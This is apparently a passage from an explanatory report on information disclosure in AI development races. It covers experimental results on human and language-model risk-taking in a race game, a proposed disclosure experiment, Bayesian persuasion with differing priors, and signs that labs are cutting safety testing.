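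The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and that attitudes to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that when a player had just chosen safely and was level with the rival, an unsafe choice by the rival in the previous round raised the player's odds of choosing unsafely by about 83 per cent.

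A player's place in the race was a weaker predictor, despite the paper's title. When both players had just been safe, each step ahead lowered a player's odds of making an unsafe choice by about 26 per cent. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in an analysis that left out first-round choices. Among players who had just been unsafe, a lead slightly raised the odds of another unsafe choice.

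All participants saw their rival's choices, progress and accumulated risk, so the experiment tested only full disclosure and cannot show whether hiding anything would have helped. The pattern suggests that people copy carelessness they can see, which fits the models in which players match each other better than those in which one player's effort discourages the other's. But these later analyses were exploratory, and each player's choice depended on everything that had happened before, so they do not establish cause. Also, a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI accident could harm everyone.

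### The same race with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons not to rely on language models as a cheaper substitute for people when testing many disclosure rules. It compared 340 sequences of human choices from this experiment with 420 from seven models, 60 from each.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
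| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is almost the same as the human average, but about half of its sequences did not fit any of the common patterns the researchers found. Humans showed all eleven patterns, while most models showed only a few. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the order reversed, and the model made unsafe choices 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last.

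Pham and colleagues also asked a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 685 questions about the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence about whether Claude Opus 5 understood the game, but it shows that sensible-looking moves do not prove understanding. This matters because an experiment on disclosure depends on players drawing the right conclusion from a message.

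### An experiment on disclosure itself

A direct test could use the running example. For each pair of participants, a computer would pick a wide or close gap with equal probability, and each participant would choose to race or hold back. Holding back would earn 0.55 or lose 1, as before, and each participant would also lose 2 if the other raced. Four groups would play the same game with different information.

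| Group | What both players learn | Predicted chance of holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | 0 |
| Full disclosure | The exact gap | 0.5 |
| 7-point mark | Whether the gap is above or below 7 points | 0.65 |
| 4.5-point mark | Whether the gap is above or below 4.5 points | 0.775 |

The last group would test whether people obey a message that leaves them almost indifferent. After each message, the experimenters should ask participants how likely a wide gap is and what they expect the other player to do. If restraint is lower than predicted, the answers would show whether participants misunderstood the message or distrusted each other.

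Each group would need about 167 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 0.5 and 0.65, if every pair played once and both members acted alike. Four groups would need more than 1,300 people, about four times as many as in the race experiment. Repeated rounds with new partners would reduce that number. A second version should give the players equal access to the rule's history but not its text, since outsiders often learn an institution's habits from its history.

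### Labs that read the same report differently

Everyone in such an experiment would start from the same odds, because the experimenters would announce them, but real labs may disagree from the start. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) analyses a sender and a recipient who begin with different beliefs but agree on what each message means.

Suppose one lab puts the chance of a wide gap at 50 per cent and another at 30 per cent. The institute reports that the lead is above the 7-point mark. The first lab's belief rises to 0.77, above the threshold of 0.645, and it holds back. The second lab's belief rises only to 0.59, and it races. If the first lab foresees this and cares whether its rival holds back, it may race too.

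The institute's own prior can also mislead it. If it believes that 70 per cent of gaps are wide while a lab believes that 30 per cent are, it can report at most 23.6 per cent of close gaps as wide. The institute expects this rule to produce restraint in 77 per cent of races, while the lab expects 47 per cent, though both have reasoned correctly from their priors. Alonso and Câmara show that, under fairly broad conditions, differences in priors give a sender another way to gain from persuasion. An institute should still be wary of counting that gain, because it is calculated from the institute's own prior, which may prove less accurate than the lab's.

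Disagreement about accidents has a similar effect. A lab that thinks its models are already safe sees less benefit in finishing its checks. If its private gain from holding back in a wide race is 0.25 instead of 0.55, it needs to be 80 per cent sure of a wide gap before it will hold back. A report above the 7-point mark makes it only 77 per cent sure, so it races even though it accepts everything in the report.

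Labs may also update their beliefs by less than Bayes' rule requires. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) shows that the concave envelope method still works for a large class of such mistakes. If a lab starts at even odds and updates only half as much as it should, a report above the 7-point mark raises its belief to 0.635, just short of the threshold, and it races. Raising the mark to about 7.4 points would make it hold back. A lab that updates by less than 29 per cent of the required amount would race even after the institute published a wide gap.

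Distrust can be one-sided as well. A lab that suspects the institute of wanting a slowdown may dismiss reports of a wide gap and believe reports of a close one. It then races after either report, and takes every report of a close gap as confirmation that the reports of a wide one were propaganda. The institute cannot correct this through its choice of mark, but it could let the lab's own experts inspect old results, or ask a tester the lab trusts to repeat some of the measurements.

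### Signs that a rule is failing

Once the rule is in force, the institute can watch for behaviour the rule was meant to prevent, but most of the warning signs also have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|
| A lab brings a launch forward after a report | A customer's deadline, or training that finished early |
| A lab shortens its safety testing | Better tools, or a smaller change to the model |
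| A lab moves safety staff or computing power to capability work | A safety project has ended |
| A lab weakens its written conditions for a pause | New management or a new law |
| A lab stops submitting models | Cost, or an order from its government |
| Labs behave the same whatever the report says | They already know the gap, or they distrust the institute |

A report and a change in behaviour can also share a cause. The institute reports a close race mostly when the race is close, and labs with other sources of information would hurry then even without the report. Simply comparing launches after good and bad reports would therefore overstate how much the rule makes labs hurry.

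There are also few launches to study. Suppose launch dates usually vary by four weeks around a lab's long-term average, and the institute wants to detect whether reports bring launches forward by two weeks. It would need about 63 launches with reports and 63 without. If three labs each launced four models a year, this would take more than ten years.

The institute can learn faster if labs tell it their plans in confidence before each report, including the launch date and hours of testing. It would then compare each lab's actions with its plans. If departures from the plan normally vary by only one week, about six launches in each group would be enough to detect a two-week shift. Labs might pad their plans to hide later cuts, so the institute should check the plans against records such as bookings for outside testers.

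Another test is to compare how labs behave after leads just below and just above the cutoff. Leads of 6.9 and 7.1 points reflect almost the same race but produce opposite messages, so a difference in behaviour is more likely to come from the message. The institute could also choose each publication date at random within a window of a few weeks. If labs cut testing short only after the report appears, and not at the same stage in other quarters, the report is more likely to be the cause. The institute would have to state in the published rule that the dates are random, or labs would look for a meaning in them.

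Even with these methods, an institute may have to act before it has statistical proof. It can state in advance which signs will trigger a change, such as two labs cutting planned testing by a quarter after the same report, and what it will do next. Labs could interpret a halt in reports as bad news, so it is safer to switch at the next scheduled date to a simpler rule that everyone already knows, such as publishing the exact gap.
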